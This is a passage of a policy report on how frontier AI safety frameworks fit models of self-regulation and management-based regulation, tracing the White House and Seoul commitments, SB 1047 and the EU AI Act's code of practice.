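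American food safety rules are an example. Inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling meat, so from 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to identify hazards at every stage of production. Each firm had to find the points where it could control each hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and plan what to do if the limit was exceeded. An AI developer's capability thresholds, evaluations and safeguards follow a similar sequence.

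Coglianese and Lazer argued that management-based regulation works best when firms differ too much for a single technical standard and government cannot easily measure the results. Both conditions plausibly hold for catastrophic AI risk. There are few developers, but their models and safeguards change quickly, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a company managed the danger well.

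Government must also decide whether to require a plan, require the firm to carry out its plan, or both. Coglianese and Lazer used a simple model to work out which is needed. In the model, C is the cost of planning and M is the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only by planning, so before then it must rely on the expected value, E(M). Without penalties, it plans if E(M) is greater than C and carries out the plan if M is greater than zero.

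| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law needs to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) > C | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing |
| No: E(M) < C | Yes: M > 0 | Planning |
| Yes: E(M) > C | No: M < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| No: E(M) < C | No: M < 0 | Both |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required only planning, on the theory that firms would find savings once they looked. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer thought the last row of the table was probably the most common situation. Food processors were an example, because investigators often cannot trace contamination to a particular plant, so a careless plant may escape the consequences.

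If P1 is the expected penalty for not planning and P2 the expected penalty for ignoring a plan, the firm plans when E(M) − C is greater than −P1, and carries out the plan when M is greater than −P2. Suppose that waiting for a working monitoring system would cost the developer in the sample commitment $50 million in lost sales, and that releasing the model without one carries a one in four chance of a $100 million fine. The expected penalty is $25 million, so on these invented figures a developer that cared only about money would release the model without waiting.

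In the model, a duty to follow one's own plan can also backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, E(M) falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that a duty to carry out plans needs to come with at least some requirements for the planning itself, because otherwise the firm may avoid planning or hide what it finds. A developer that faces fines for breaking its safety framework but has complete freedom over its contents has a similar reason to promise less.

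A regulator can deal with this by approving each plan before the firm uses it, but management-based regulation does not always include that step. The regulator can instead keep plans on file without approving them, or check them later during an inspection or after an accident. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance and the United States did not, apparently because the US Food and Drug Administration had fewer resources relative to the number of sites it covered.

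The American results were poor. The agency inspected fish processors only once a year, and in about half of those inspections the product line it had chosen was not running, so the inspector could look only at paperwork. Three years into the programme, most processors still had plans that did not comply with the rule. Management-based regulation relies on firms knowing their hazards better than the regulator does, so even a better-funded inspector would have trouble noticing when a firm left a hazard out of its plan. Private auditors can add capacity, though Coglianese and Lazer expected auditors whom the firm chooses and pays to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors.

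*Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, by Coglianese and Mendelson (2010), treats the two as separate alternatives to conventional regulation, in which government restricts what businesses do by threatening penalties. In *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, Coglianese (2020) defines meta-regulation as deliberate efforts to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations, and notes that people sometimes call this strategy "management-based regulation".

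Keeping the terms meta-regulation and management-based regulation apart is useful because government can induce a firm to do something without requiring it. The California safety programme that Rees studied was meta-regulation. It offered contractors an end to routine inspections if they ran their own safety committees, but they could decline to take part. Management-based regulation, in the narrower sense, imposes a legal duty to plan. A threat to legislate unless an industry writes a code could also count as meta-regulation, so the concept overlaps with Black's coerced type.

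### Where the typologies conflict

Some of the disagreements are only about names. The Australian checkout code was co-regulation for Ayres and Braithwaite, quasi-regulation for the Commonwealth Interdepartmental Committee on Quasi-regulation, and coerced self-regulation in Black's terms.

Two Australian government bodies classified the same telecommunications codes differently. Legislation allowed the industry to write codes on matters such as billing and complaints. Compliance was voluntary, but the Australian Communications Authority could direct a particular company to comply. The Commonwealth Interdepartmental Committee on Quasi-regulation classed these codes as quasi-regulation, while the Productivity Commission used them to illustrate co-regulation. Both described the same arrangement, but the Productivity Commission's later guide had an extra category for codes backed by legislation.

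"Co-regulation" has the least consistent meaning of these terms. Ayres and Braithwaite reserved it for industry associations under some government oversight, and Ogus used it in much the same way. The Productivity Commission's definition required legislative backing. Black reported that some people apply the term to self-regulation under threat, which may involve no oversight, approval or legislation. EU law has its own definition. Anyone who calls an AI scheme co-regulatory therefore has to say which meaning they intend.

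A more substantial disagreement is whether self-regulation requires a group. Black's four types all describe collectives. Black treated rules inside one organisation as a separate meaning of the term, in which it matters less whether the organisation acts voluntarily or under a legal duty. Official usage varies too. Canadian officials reserved "self-regulation" for professions with delegated powers, and insisted that there was "nothing voluntary" about it. By contrast, the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulatory forms* accepts that video-sharing websites' procedures for handling content, such as YouTube's review of videos that users flag, may count as self-regulation.

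A safety framework is also one firm's own document. One can still classify it as voluntary, coerced, sanctioned or mandated by asking Black's questions about a single company, but this analogy is limited. Ogus explained that an industry body has a reason to punish a member that lowers its standards, because the other members' reputations suffer too. When a developer breaks its own framework, its competitors' reputations may also suffer, but the framework gives them no power to discipline it.

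### Six questions for classifying a scheme

The names are unreliable, so it is safer to ask who does what. Thomann (2017), in *The Notions of Regulation and Self-Regulation in Political Science*, took a similar approach to definitions of regulation, asking what is regulated, who regulates and how. The six jobs in the earlier account of Anthropic's policy are a more detailed test, and most of them come from distinctions in the literature. Black's types depend heavily on who starts a scheme, who writes the rules and who approves them. Verified self-regulation depends on who monitors compliance, and Ogus's scale of legal force depends on what happens after a breach.

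This report adds a separate question, who can amend the rules, because a developer that is free to amend its framework can delete a promise instead of breaking it, as the sample commitment showed. Ogus noticed that private rules are cheaper to amend, and the Australian consultant reported that agencies liked codes partly because they could sometimes change them without going to Parliament. Both were discussing convenience, and neither distinguished types of self-regulation by who could amend the rules.

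In the table, "open" means that the definition does not settle the answer. Most of the last column is inference, for the same reason.

| Type | Starts | Writes | Approves | Monitors | Punishes | Amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Industry | Industry | Industry | Industry | Industry | Industry |
| Coerced | Industry, under threat of legislation | Industry | Industry | Industry | Industry | Industry, at the risk of reviving the threat |
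| Sanctioned | Open | Industry | Government | Open, usually industry | Open, usually industry | Industry, probably with new approval |
| Mandated | Government | Industry, within a government framework | Open | Industry | Industry | Industry, within the framework |
| Enforced, in Braithwaite's full model | Government | Each firm | Government | The firm's compliance group and government inspectors | Government | The firm, with government approval |
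| Quasi-regulation | Industry or government | Industry or government | Open; government may endorse | Industry or government | Open; often no direct legal penalty | Whoever issued the rules |
| Co-regulation, in the Australian sense | Industry or government | Industry | Open | Usually industry | Industry or government, with legislative backing | Open |
| Management-based regulation | Government | Each firm | Government, but only in some schemes | The firm, with inspectors or auditors | Government | The firm, within the legal criteria |

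Verification changes only the monitoring column and can apply to any row. For example, a developer that hires an excellent auditor may still write, approve and amend its framework alone.

If the developer in the sample commitment released its model without the promised monitoring system, the response would depend on the type of self-regulation. A government that had coerced the industry into self-regulation could carry out its threat and legislate, but that might take years, and the new law would also apply to competitors that had kept their promises. A government that had only approved the framework could withdraw its approval, but approval alone does not give it the power to fine anyone. Under mandated self-regulation, the body with the duty to enforce the rules would have to act first. If that body was the developer, government would need some power to intervene if the developer failed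 to act.

A regulator with a power like the one over Australian telecommunications companies could order this developer to keep its promise. The developer would then have to defy a public authority to keep the model on sale. Whether management-based regulation would help depends on which duties the law contains. A law that required only planning, like the one in Massachusetts, would not help, because the developer had a good plan and ignored it.

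### How a scheme changes type

A scheme can also move from one row of the table to another. Businesses told the Australian committee about what it called regulatory "creep", in which an industry starts a scheme on its own, the scheme becomes accepted practice, a government agency approves it in some form, and eventually it may become law. The committee's example was an ombudsman scheme for complaints about banks, which the banks ran and paid for themselves. The scheme later became linked to the Code of Banking Practice. A committee of officials had developed the code, the banks implemented it, and a government body reported on it every year.

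The banks could keep handling complaints much as before, but officials had now written the surrounding code and a public body was monitoring it. Judged by the six questions, government had at least partly taken over the writing and monitoring, so the arrangement had moved from self-regulation to quasi-regulation. The Commonwealth Interdepartmental Committee on Quasi-regulation thought a scheme would move further towards explicit regulation if Parliament allowed a code to become mandatory for any company that did not follow it voluntarily.

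Companies that expect their voluntary rules to become law have a reason to make them less ambitious at the start. The committee observed that industries often aim at best practice in their voluntary codes, whereas mandatory rules are supposed to set the minimum necessary to achieve a goal. A government that makes a best-practice code compulsory may therefore impose more than it needs to. Some representatives of Australian day-care centres made this complaint about their accreditation system, because centres had to meet its standards before parents could receive financial assistance.

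The sample commitment could change type even if its wording stayed the same. A developer might first publish its promise about the monitoring system without government involvement. A minister might then endorse the framework, and a later statute might let a regulator order the developer to follow it.

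## Whether the first frameworks were voluntary or coerced, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, when no law required one. The lack of a legal requirement does not make the frameworks voluntary in Black's sense, because a government can push companies into regulating themselves without passing a law. In those months the American and British governments asked AI developers for safety promises, and legislators were discussing binding rules.

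### From the White House to Seoul

In May 2023 AI chief executives met officials at the White House, and a Senate committee held the first of several hearings on how to regulate AI. On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have experts attack new models to look for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could do, study risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

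The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. For the September group, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best, presumably because few of those companies would ever build the most powerful model.

A company could keep all eight commitments and still release a model that had failed its tests. The commitments required the company to test the model and report the results, but they set no level of danger at which it had to stop.

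The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, announced on 19 September (Anthropic 2023), did set such levels. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely copied from the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, where a model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is not yet useful to an attacker. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model if expert red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". It also promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures.

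The same month, the British Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government published its own list of possible practices that day.

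One of them, "responsible capability scaling", closely resembled a safety framework. In the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), it meant setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to safeguards for each threshold, and preparing to pause if the safeguards were missing. The government said thresholds should be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It also suggested that a developer tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing the model.

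Few of the companies had anything like this ready. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, fifteen researchers scored the six companies' published policies against the 42 practices on the government's list, giving up to two points for each. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished one. Because the scores came from a quick reading of documents, they show which companies had written most about the government's topics but are weak evidence of how safely each one worked.

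OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The framework rated models from "low" to "critical" on four risks: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. With safeguards in place, a model had to be rated "medium" or below for OpenAI to deploy it, and "high" or below for OpenAI to develop it further.

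Google DeepMind was the third company to announce a framework. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), published on 17 May 2024, set "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework at a summit in Seoul the following week.

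At that summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised governments that it would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and would not develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. Three companies had already written such frameworks on their own timetables.

California came close to giving these documents legal force. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it, publish a redacted copy and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. No official would have had to approve the protocol, but the state attorney general could have sued over a breach. The legislature passed it in August.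 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that the bill singled out models by their size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### Who did the six jobs

| Job | White House commitments | The first three frameworks | SB 1047, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | The White House, with the companies | Each developer, with some government encouragement | The legislature |
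| Writing | The White House, with the companies' agreement | Each developer | Each developer, within criteria in the statute |
| Approving | Each company, by signing | The developer; at Anthropic, its board | The developer |
| Monitoring | Nobody | The developer, with any outsiders it chose to involve | The developer, an outside auditor and the attorney general |
| Punishing | Nobody | The developer | The courts, if the attorney general sued |
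| Amending | No stated procedure | The developer | The developer, after a yearly review |

The middle column supports calling the frameworks voluntary. No statute required them, no outsider could impose a penalty, and each developer could rewrite its own framework. OpenAI called its framework "a living document", and Anthropic described its policy as a "current best guess" that would need rapid changes.

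But those facts cannot settle whether the frameworks were voluntary or coerced, because the two kinds of self-regulation differ only in why they start. The lack of a legal penalty for a breach rules out mandated self-regulation, but companies may still have been coerced into adopting the frameworks.

The White House commitments, despite their name, were not voluntary in Black's sense, since the White House asked for them, published them and announced who had signed. Whether the frameworks were voluntary depends on how far official encouragement led each developer to adopt one.

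### Looking for a threat

Evidence of coercion could include an official telling companies to regulate themselves or face a law, or companies acting soon after a bill appeared and losing interest once it failed. If companies that the threatened law would not have covered adopted the same rules, that would be evidence against coercion.

The White House came closest to an explicit threat. Its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, said the administration was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The text of the commitments calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

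This was a strong signal that rules were coming, but a regulatory threat normally lets companies avoid the rules by regulating themselves. The Australian retailers, for instance, had accepted their checkout code as an alternative to a pricing bill. The White House offered AI companies no such bargain. It said that new laws would be necessary even though the companies had signed, and the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. A developer might still have hoped that good behaviour would delay a law, or that legislators would copy rules it already followed. Either hope would be a sensible reason to write a framework early, but acting on it is closer to anticipating regulation than to being forced by it.

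The case for coercion is weakest for Anthropic. Its policy went well beyond anything the White House had asked for, and the main outside influence on it was a research organisation, ARC Evals (later METR). The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* reports that ARC Evals helped Anthropic write the policy and, a few days after its release, published its own outline of what such policies should contain. Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British request, that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy.

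Two details complicate this. Anthropic acknowledged that its level 2 measures overlapped significantly with its White House commitments. The British request also dates from the month in which Anthropic published its policy, and the public record does not show which came first. In its reply, Anthropic welcomed Britain's support for responsible capability scaling, said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and added, "This motivated the publication" of its own. "This" could refer to Anthropic's wish or to Britain's support. Even if it refers to Britain's support, British officials had encouraged Anthropic without threatening it, and it seems unlikely that a company could draft such a policy and get its board's approval within three weeks of a minister's letter.

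OpenAI gave government a larger role in its account. It presented the Preparedness Framework as another way to meet its July commitments, and it had told the British government in October that a policy was coming. But the July commitments contained no thresholds and no duty to hold a model back. OpenAI had closer precedents for those features. It credited other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies, and the Federation of American Scientists found its framework structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline. SB 1047 cannot have been the cause, since Wiener introduced it two months later. Official encouragement and a competitor's example explain the framework at least as well as fear of a statute.

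The timing of Google DeepMind's framework fits government influence better. The company published it four days before the Seoul summit began, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature and the European Union was completing its AI Act. But a company can use a summit to announce something it has already written, and Google DeepMind had told the British government seven months earlier, before SB 1047 existed, that it was preparing its risk management for future models. The bill might have sped up the work, though no public statement by the company links the two. The EU law was hardly a threat in Black's sense, because it would apply whatever the company published.

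The list of Seoul signatories offers a rough check on whether the threat of American regulation explains the commitments, because it includes companies based elsewhere. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* names all sixteen, among them Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. A California bill does not easily explain why these companies signed. However, some of them may have wanted access to the American market or faced pressure at home, and signing was much easier than writing a framework. Nineteen months later, METR counted only twelve companies with a published framework.

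Magic, a small American developer of coding models, may be a better example. It was on neither the White House nor the Seoul list. METR noted that Magic had promised not to deploy frontier coding models without first testing them for dangerous capabilities and putting protections in place. Magic was still exposed to American legislation, but no government appears to have asked it for this promise.

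The veto of SB 1047 provides one more test, because developers might have relaxed their frameworks afterward if the bill had been sustaining them. Anthropic brought a revised policy into effect sixteen days after the veto. It kept the central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic attributed the changes to a year's experience. Nothing in the episode suggests that Anthropic had been waiting for the bill to fail. However, this is only one company, and the threat of regulation remained, since Europe had a law and California could pass another bill.

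The evidence does not establish that any of the three developers was coerced. It does not rule out coercion either, because companies rarely publish their discussions of such decisions. Of the three, Anthropic's policy comes closest to Black's voluntary type.

### Commitments that governments endorsed

Much of the official activity fits the Australian category of quasi-regulation better, since governments backed promises that had no direct legal force. The White House commitments are a clear example because the US government published them, expected the signatories to follow them, and promised to remind them of their responsibilities. The Seoul commitments are another, because governments convened the summit and companies signed a common text.

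The frameworks are harder to fit into this category. In a statement to the UK Parliament in November 2023, a minister said the government was pleased that leading developers had published safety policies, and that publication would let the public scrutinise them. The statement endorsed publication, but not Anthropic's definition of level 3 or any other company's thresholds. The UK Government had written that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and that companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them.

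After Seoul, sixteen companies had promised governments that they would have a framework and keep to its limits. That promise was quasi-regulation, but each company still decided what its framework contained, including where the limits lay. A company could therefore fulfil the first part of the promise with a weak framework, whose limits would be easy to keep to.

### Self-regulation as a first step

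Many people who supported the early frameworks did not expect them to be enough. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which came out in July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments, called industry self-regulation "an important first step" but argued that government would have to help set standards and make sure companies complied. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although the paper notes that contributors did not necessarily agree with all of it.

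They saw self-regulation partly as preparation, because voluntary standards and outside certification would build up a supply of people, tests and organisations that a regulator could use later. For enforcement they considered a public authority that could name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market, and a licence required before deploying, or perhaps even developing, a frontier model. They thought licences were justified only for the most dangerous activities, and that requiring them for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk warranted.

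A year later, in *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assumed that self-regulation would not reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because developers' incentives do not match the public interest. But they also assumed that developers were best placed to invent new safety practices, and that regulators had limited expertise and information. A regulator in that position can judge a company's practices more easily than it can write detailed rules. Braithwaite had made much the same argument in 1982.

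Schuett and colleagues proposed that the law require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping frontier systems safe and secure, and that regulators and third parties closely monitor how they did so. More specific rules could follow as knowledge improved. Broad principles adapt well to a changing technology but take a lot of work to enforce, since someone must decide case by case what "safe" means. They therefore wanted governments to build up regulatory expertise urgently. Without that expertise, such a legal duty might add little to a voluntary framework.

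In 2023 Anthropic hoped that its policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers" and other companies, and that competition between developers would turn into a "race to the top" on safety. A company that wants others to have to follow similar rules does not appear to be acting under duress. But it also stands to gain if the law copies its approach, and the policy required few changes from Anthropic at first, since the more demanding commitments concerned models that did not yet exist. The level 2 measures were its existing standards, and it assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude.

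### How far companies kept their White House promises

No one was required to check whether the signatories kept the White House commitments. The most thorough attempt came two years later, in an academic paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used external red-teaming or had a programme to detect insider threats. They scored sixteen companies on evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

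The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

The study cannot show that signing early made companies behave better, or that the commitments changed anything, because it has no record of what the companies would have done without them. The July group consisted of Inflection, which scored 36.7%, and six large developers that averaged 74.4% and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Those six had more staff, more models and probably more reason to publish safety documents whether or not they had signed anything. Wang and colleagues suggested that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

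Results for individual promises varied much more than the averages suggest. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Labelling of AI-generated content scored 92.2%, but many companies got their points automatically because they made no audio or image models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the dangers on the White House list, and only they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

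Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, while its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure fits the individual scores better, since the three best companies reached only 66.7%. Secrecy explains part of the low scores, because describing security measures in detail can help a thief. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with that score may have had good undisclosed protections.

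Generous scoring worked in the opposite direction, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of some abuse. The researchers also had to decide what phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams" required. Two years after the companies made their promises, careful outsiders could still tell only how much each company had chosen to disclose.

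### The sample commitment before any statute

The promise in the sample commitment would not have looked out of place in 2024. Under OpenAI's first framework, for example, a model rated "high" for cyber risk if it could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI could not deploy such a model until safeguards brought the rating down to "medium".

Releasing the model while its monitoring system was failing would have broken the developer's own framework but not necessarily its White House commitments. If the developer had red-teamed the model properly and published the poor results, it would have met those commitments on testing and reporting. If it had also signed the Seoul commitments, it would have broken its promise to keep risks below its own thresholds. Ministers could have criticised the company, but the Seoul text gave them no power to fine it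 or withdraw the model.

The remaining consequence of a broken promise was damage to the developer's reputation. Customers might leave, employees might resign, and legislators might cite the case to support the next bill. These reactions depended on people finding out, and in 2024 outsiders usually learned that a safeguard had failed its tests only if the developer or someone inside it disclosed it. Even then, a large business customer that wanted the most capable model might decide that the broken promise did not concern it.

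General law might have offered a way to enforce the promise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, including false statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. The developer left its promise on its website while selling a model that violated it, which would help the commission's case. The commission would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers, many of whom may never have read the framework. The case would have been much weaker if the developer had deleted the promise on the morning of the release.

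Contract law would protect only those who had a contract with the developer. A bank or government department that had written the safeguard into its purchase agreement could sue for a breach if it could show a loss or the agreement allowed it to cancel. A hospital whose systems went down because a customer had used the model to attack them would usually have no agreement with the developer.

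## The EU AI Act and its code of practice, 2024 to 2026

A developer that broke its own safety framework in 2024 risked damage to its reputation and perhaps a legal case under general law. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, added oversight by a regulator. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that break them.

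The requirement to write a safety framework for these models comes from a code of practice, which companies may sign or decline, rather than from the Act itself. The Act, the code and each company's framework therefore need to be considered separately.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 covers every provider, meaning a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a provider to keep technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request. The provider must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

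A systemic risk is one that could significantly affect the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights. Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk extra duties. According to RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, they must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

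The Act first tests whether a model poses a systemic risk by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. METR notes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief by Prović and Lisa Soder (2025), estimated that about 33 models were above the threshold in July 2025, although the code's drafters expected the strictest rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies. The gap may be smaller than it appears, since one company can have several models.

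Article 55 is management-based regulation in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. It lets the company choose its method and does not specify how far the company must reduce a risk, such as that of a cyber attack, before it releases a model. Two developers could interpret the requirement to "assess and mitigate" very differently, and the code of practice is supposed to reduce those differences.

### What signing brings

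Article 56 provides for codes that spell out how to meet these duties. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code until the EU has a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Such standards can take years to write, but the duties for models began to apply a year after the Act entered into force.

Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. A standard brings a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume that a company following it complies with the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. AI Frontiers'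 *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary by Henry Papadatos, mistakenly claimed that the code did bring this presumption.

The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The Commission has announced that it will generally trust signatories more and focus on whether they keep their commitments under the code. It also takes those commitments into account when it sets a fine, as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out.

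A company that does not sign the code has the same duties under the Act. It must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission" under Article 53 for the basic duties and Article 55 for systemic-risk models. In practice, it has to explain its own methods to the AI Office and can expect more questions. The code comes close to the second level on Ogus's scale of legal force, where a company can depart from a code of practice if it shows that other conduct met the goal. It is somewhat weaker because following it creates no presumption in the company's favour.

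### How thirteen experts came to write the code

The idea of a code for these models came from national governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for what were then called foundation models, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had suggested codes in its version of the rules. Negotiators added them in the closed talks that settled the final text.

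"Mandatory self-regulation" is close to Black's mandated type. The EU departed from that type in that independent experts, not industry, drafted the code. The AI Office appointed thirteen of these experts, all unpaid. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and the risk researcher Matthias Samwald chaired the work on the safety chapter, with six vice-chairs.

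An opening consultation on the code drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting in September 2024. Three public drafts followed, each with a round of comments. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Developers had better access than other participants. The AI Office invited them to special workshops with the chairs, while most campaigners and academics had to rely on written comments and four large meetings at which few people could speak. The Act partly supports this arrangement, since it lets providers "participate" in drawing up a code and other groups only "support the process". But the experts did not need the companies' consent, and they adopted some rules that many participants opposed.

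It is hard to tell how much the companies influenced the text. The code would have had little value if every large developer had refused to sign it, so the drafters had a strong reason to avoid rules that companies would not accept. The chairs also signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

An April 2025 article in Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, argued that the code's third draft went beyond the duties in the Act, and that the Commission would overstep its powers if it approved the draft unchanged. The final text differed from that draft, so the criticism may not apply to it. But the final code still explicitly requires a safety framework, which Article 55 does not.

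On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the AI Office and the European AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, published assessments that found the code adequate. It was unclear at the time whether these assessments made it an "approved" code. The Act also let the Commission approve a code through a formal implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, but the Commission had not done so.

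The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, largely settled the question by abolishing that power. The European Union now expects providers to be able to rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. The Commission makes that assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and must publish it. The change also weakened the objection in Verfassungsblog, because the Commission can no longer turn the experts' text into a rule for the whole market by approving it.

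Twenty-six companies signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign.

### The framework a signatory must have

The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the code's commitments. In the first commitment of the safety chapter, signatories promise to adopt "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" that describes how they will keep systemic risks acceptable. They commit to creating, implementing and updating the framework, and to notifying the AI Office of it.

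The framework the code requires resembles those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written voluntarily, but the code specifies more of its content. A framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces risk, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and who inside the company is responsible. Signatories must consider four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They must also define measurable risk levels in advance, based on what a model can do. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, for instance, so the company has to cover that risk elsewhere to comply with the code.

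Other commitments require a signatory to use its framework when making decisions about its models. The signatory sets criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to each model, and decides on that basis "whether or not to proceed" with development, release or use. It also commits to safeguards that make the risk acceptable by those criteria. Before placing a model on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes the model and explains why the signatory considers its risks acceptable.

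METR reports that signatories to the code should also engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for their most capable ones. They do not have to if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release.

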